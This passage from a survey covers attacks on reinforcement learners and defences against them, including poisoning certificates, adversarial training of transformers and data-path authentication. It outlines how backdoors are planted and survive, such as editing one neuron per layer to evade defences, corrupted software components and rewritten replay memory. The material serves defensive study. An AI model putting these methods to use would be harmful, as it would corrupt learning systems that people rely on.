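Many of the attacks on deep learners also alter more episodes than the limit allows. If a backdoor attacker alters 0.3 per cent of steps at random and episodes last 1,000 steps, about 95 per cent of episodes contain at least one altered step, so a small share of altered steps can mean a very large ε. The policy induction attack on Pong altered every frame.

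Computing the direction of greatest variation also takes a lot of memory and time for large networks. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the same approach would work with PPO or SAC.

### Certificates for fixed data sets

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular action, or push the policy's reward below a particular level. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, introduced the first certificates against poisoning for general offline reinforcement learning. Their method splits the data so that each false record can affect only a small part of the learner:

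1. A fixed function assigns each trajectory (a recorded sequence of transitions) to one of u groups, using only the contents of that trajectory.
2. The learner trains a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, the policies vote, and the learner takes the action with the most votes.

Adding or removing a trajectory affects one group and so at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old version and the new one may belong to different groups. Each changed vote can switch from the leading action to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The leading action therefore still wins after K changes if its original lead was more than 2K.

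Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote for a car to brake, 10 vote to steer and 5 vote to continue. Braking leads by 25 votes, so the car will still brake after any 12 changes to the training data, or six replaced trajectories. Someone who already has the poisoned data can apply the same reasoning in reverse. If the lead exceeds 2K and the attacker made at most K changes, the clean data would have produced the same action.

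The certificates are often weakest in the states that matter most, such as when the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle. Wu and colleagues therefore also combine the policies' votes over several recent states. Suppose there are two actions, and the same one leads by 4, 20 and 24 votes in three consecutive states. The vote in the first state can withstand only one altered policy by itself. The combined lead is 48, and one altered policy can reduce it by at most 6, so the combined vote can withstand seven. Combining votes may, however, make the learner slower to react when the right action suddenly changes.

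Wu and colleagues certify the total reward by working out which actions an attacker could cause in each state and searching the resulting paths for the lowest reward. They computed certificates in three environments with three offline algorithms and found that voting over several states could improve the certificates significantly.

A certificate doesn't need a separate test against adaptive attackers, because the proof covers every attacker within the limit, including one who knows the grouping function. But even if all 50 policies agree, the vote is certain to withstand only 24 changes, or 12 replaced trajectories, which is 0.12 per cent of a data set of 10,000. Using 500 groups would raise the limit about tenfold but leave each policy only 20 trajectories to learn from.

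Realistic attacks can exceed this limit. The CS-GBA attack rewrites 5 per cent of transitions. If those transitions were spread at random over 200-step trajectories, almost every trajectory would contain at least one, and the certificate would guarantee nothing.

Differential privacy can also provide a certificate. A differentially private training method adds enough noise that including or removing any one record changes the probability of each possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε now measures privacy. For r records, the factor is at most e^(rε). In the simplest case, where rewards are never negative, the expected reward after the attack is therefore at least e^(−rε) times the expected reward without it. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is about 61 per cent of the original expected reward after 5 changes and about 5 per cent after 30. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee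 but generally requires more noise, which makes learning harder.

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this approach to certify both single actions and the policy as a whole. The policy certificate gives a lower bound on the expected reward that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any attack of size r.

This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training method and how much noise it adds, as long as the attacker chooses the false data without knowing the noise values drawn. An attacker who knew the random seed in advance could calculate exactly which policy each version of the data would produce, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

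Neither kind of certificate applies directly to a learner that collects its own data. One altered episode can change the policy, which then affects the contents of every later episode, so the attacker also influences data it never altered. The bounds for filtered policy gradient are closer to a guarantee for that setting.

### Training a learner against attackers

Sasnauskas and colleagues trained their in-context learners to resist false rewards. They started with a decision-pretrained transformer, a model that predicts the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. They then ran 200 tasks in parallel, each with its own attacker, and repeated the following steps:

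1. The transformer acts in each task while the attacker falsifies 40 per cent of the rewards.
2. Each attacker uses reinforcement learning to reduce the transformer's true reward, and pays a penalty if its changes exceed a budget.
3. The transformer trains to predict the best action from the corrupted record, using correct answers supplied by the researchers.

In the five-option task, the researchers tested each transformer against attackers trained on a different copy of it. The transformers' regret over 500 steps averaged 24, compared with 64 for a transformer without this extra training. Conventional algorithms did even worse. One designed to tolerate false rewards had a regret of 83 when the attackers were trained specifically against it. In a second task, with ten options whose rewards depended on shared features, the trained transformer had a regret of 2.5, compared with about 37 for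 an algorithm designed for corrupted rewards.

The attackers in those tests followed fixed rules, and a transformer trained only against such attackers did badly against adaptive ones. Training it against adaptive attackers reduced its regret against adaptive attackers from 88 to 37, but raised its regret from 23 to 38 against fixed-rule attackers and from 14 to 21 without an attack. This tests the defence directly against attackers that adapted to it, although they came from the same family as the attackers used in training.

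The researchers also used a five-by-five grid with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other. The table gives the average total reward per 200-step episode.

| Learner | Under attackers trained against it | Without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained against attackers | 242 | 267 |
| Ordinary transformer | 144 | 307 |
| Natural policy gradient | 229 | 242 |
| Q-learning | 225 | 226 |

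Training against attackers reduced the transformer's reward in normal conditions by about 13 per cent. The natural policy gradient lost only 5 per cent under attack, which fits its theoretical robustness to bounded false rewards, but it needed 100 episodes of practice on each task. The figures also overstate the robustness of the two conventional learners, because their attackers trained for only 5 rounds instead of 300. When Q-learning faced the attackers trained against the robust transformer, its reward fell to 198. None of the attackers on the grid were adaptive.

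This defence protects what the transformer learns from its record after deployment. Preparing the transformer requires clean tasks and correct answers, so an attacker who poisoned the preparation could still corrupt it. In the five-option task, replacing 30 per cent of the correct answers with the second-best option raised the regret under attack from 24 to 41.

### Removing backdoors after training

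A developer who suspects a backdoor could train the model further on clean data to try to remove it. This may not work, because the trigger rarely or never appears in clean data, so few updates, if any, directly correct the model's response to it. Normal performance is also a poor indicator of a backdoor, since the best attacks hardly affect it.

Vyas and colleagues describe two attacks that defeat current methods of removing backdoors. One uses the corrupted storage component, and its backdoor survives retraining. The researchers assume that defenders keep using the same software, so a developer who replaced the component before retraining would avoid the problem.

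In the second attack, the attacker edits the parameters of a trained model. The attacker picks one neuron in each layer. The neuron in the first layer will respond differently when the trigger is present, and the later neurons pass this signal on until it produces the chosen action. The attack takes minutes on a graphics processor and needs no training data. In tests on Atari games, it evaded two leading backdoor defences, published in 2023 and 2024. Any replacement for those defences will need testing against attackers who know how the new defence works.

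Downloading a fresh copy of the model does not help if the attacker has uploaded the altered version under a similar name. A developer can guard against this attack by checking the file against the original author's signature.

### Protecting the data path

Ordinary security engineering can block many attacks before they reach an update. For example, a camera can compute a code from each image, a step number and a secret key, then attach the code to the frame. The learner recomputes the code and rejects any frame that does not match. An attacker without the key cannot alter a frame undetected, even if they can predict how the altered frame would affect the update.

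| Measure | Attacks it would block | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated sensor readings | Changes to frames on their way to the learner, as in the policy induction attack | Moved obstacles, or lasers aimed at a camera |
| Authenticated rewards with step numbers | Rewards altered or reassigned in transit, as in action evasion and reward delay | Fake anger from a chatbot's user, or a reward based on false GPS signals |
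| Protected replay memory, checked at each use | Rewritten episodes, as in SleeperNets, and altered batches | Data that was false before the learner stored it |
| Trusted simulators and software components | Daze and the corrupted storage component | Tampering with sensors after deployment |
| Signed model files | Edits to a finished model's parameters | Backdoors that the model acquired in training |

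A signature proves where a reading came from, but it does not prevent an attacker from changing what the sensor observes. If someone moves an obstacle, an uncompromised camera will sign an accurate image of the altered scene. Behzadan and Munir also list actuators, the parts that carry out a learner's actions, as a target. Signed readings do not stop tampering with actuators, but a separate sensor that records what the machine did would expose it.

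Software needs similar checks. Vyas and colleagues cite torchtriton, where attackers exploited the order in which an installer searched for packages to make it fetch a malicious one. Pinning every component to an exact version and checksum would stop this kind of substitution, but not a backdoor that the component's own author added.

There is little evidence on how these measures perform against attackers who adapt to them. One partial measure, rejecting rewards that arrive out of order, barely weakened the reward delay attacks of Sarkar and colleagues. Step numbers would let the learner match a late reward to the right action, but could not recover a reward that the attacker had dropped. The learner would have to discard that transition, so an attacker could still choose which experience the learner trained on. An attacker who controls the training machine, as in SleeperNets, could also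 switch off the checks or sign false data, unless the keys and checks are on separate hardware.
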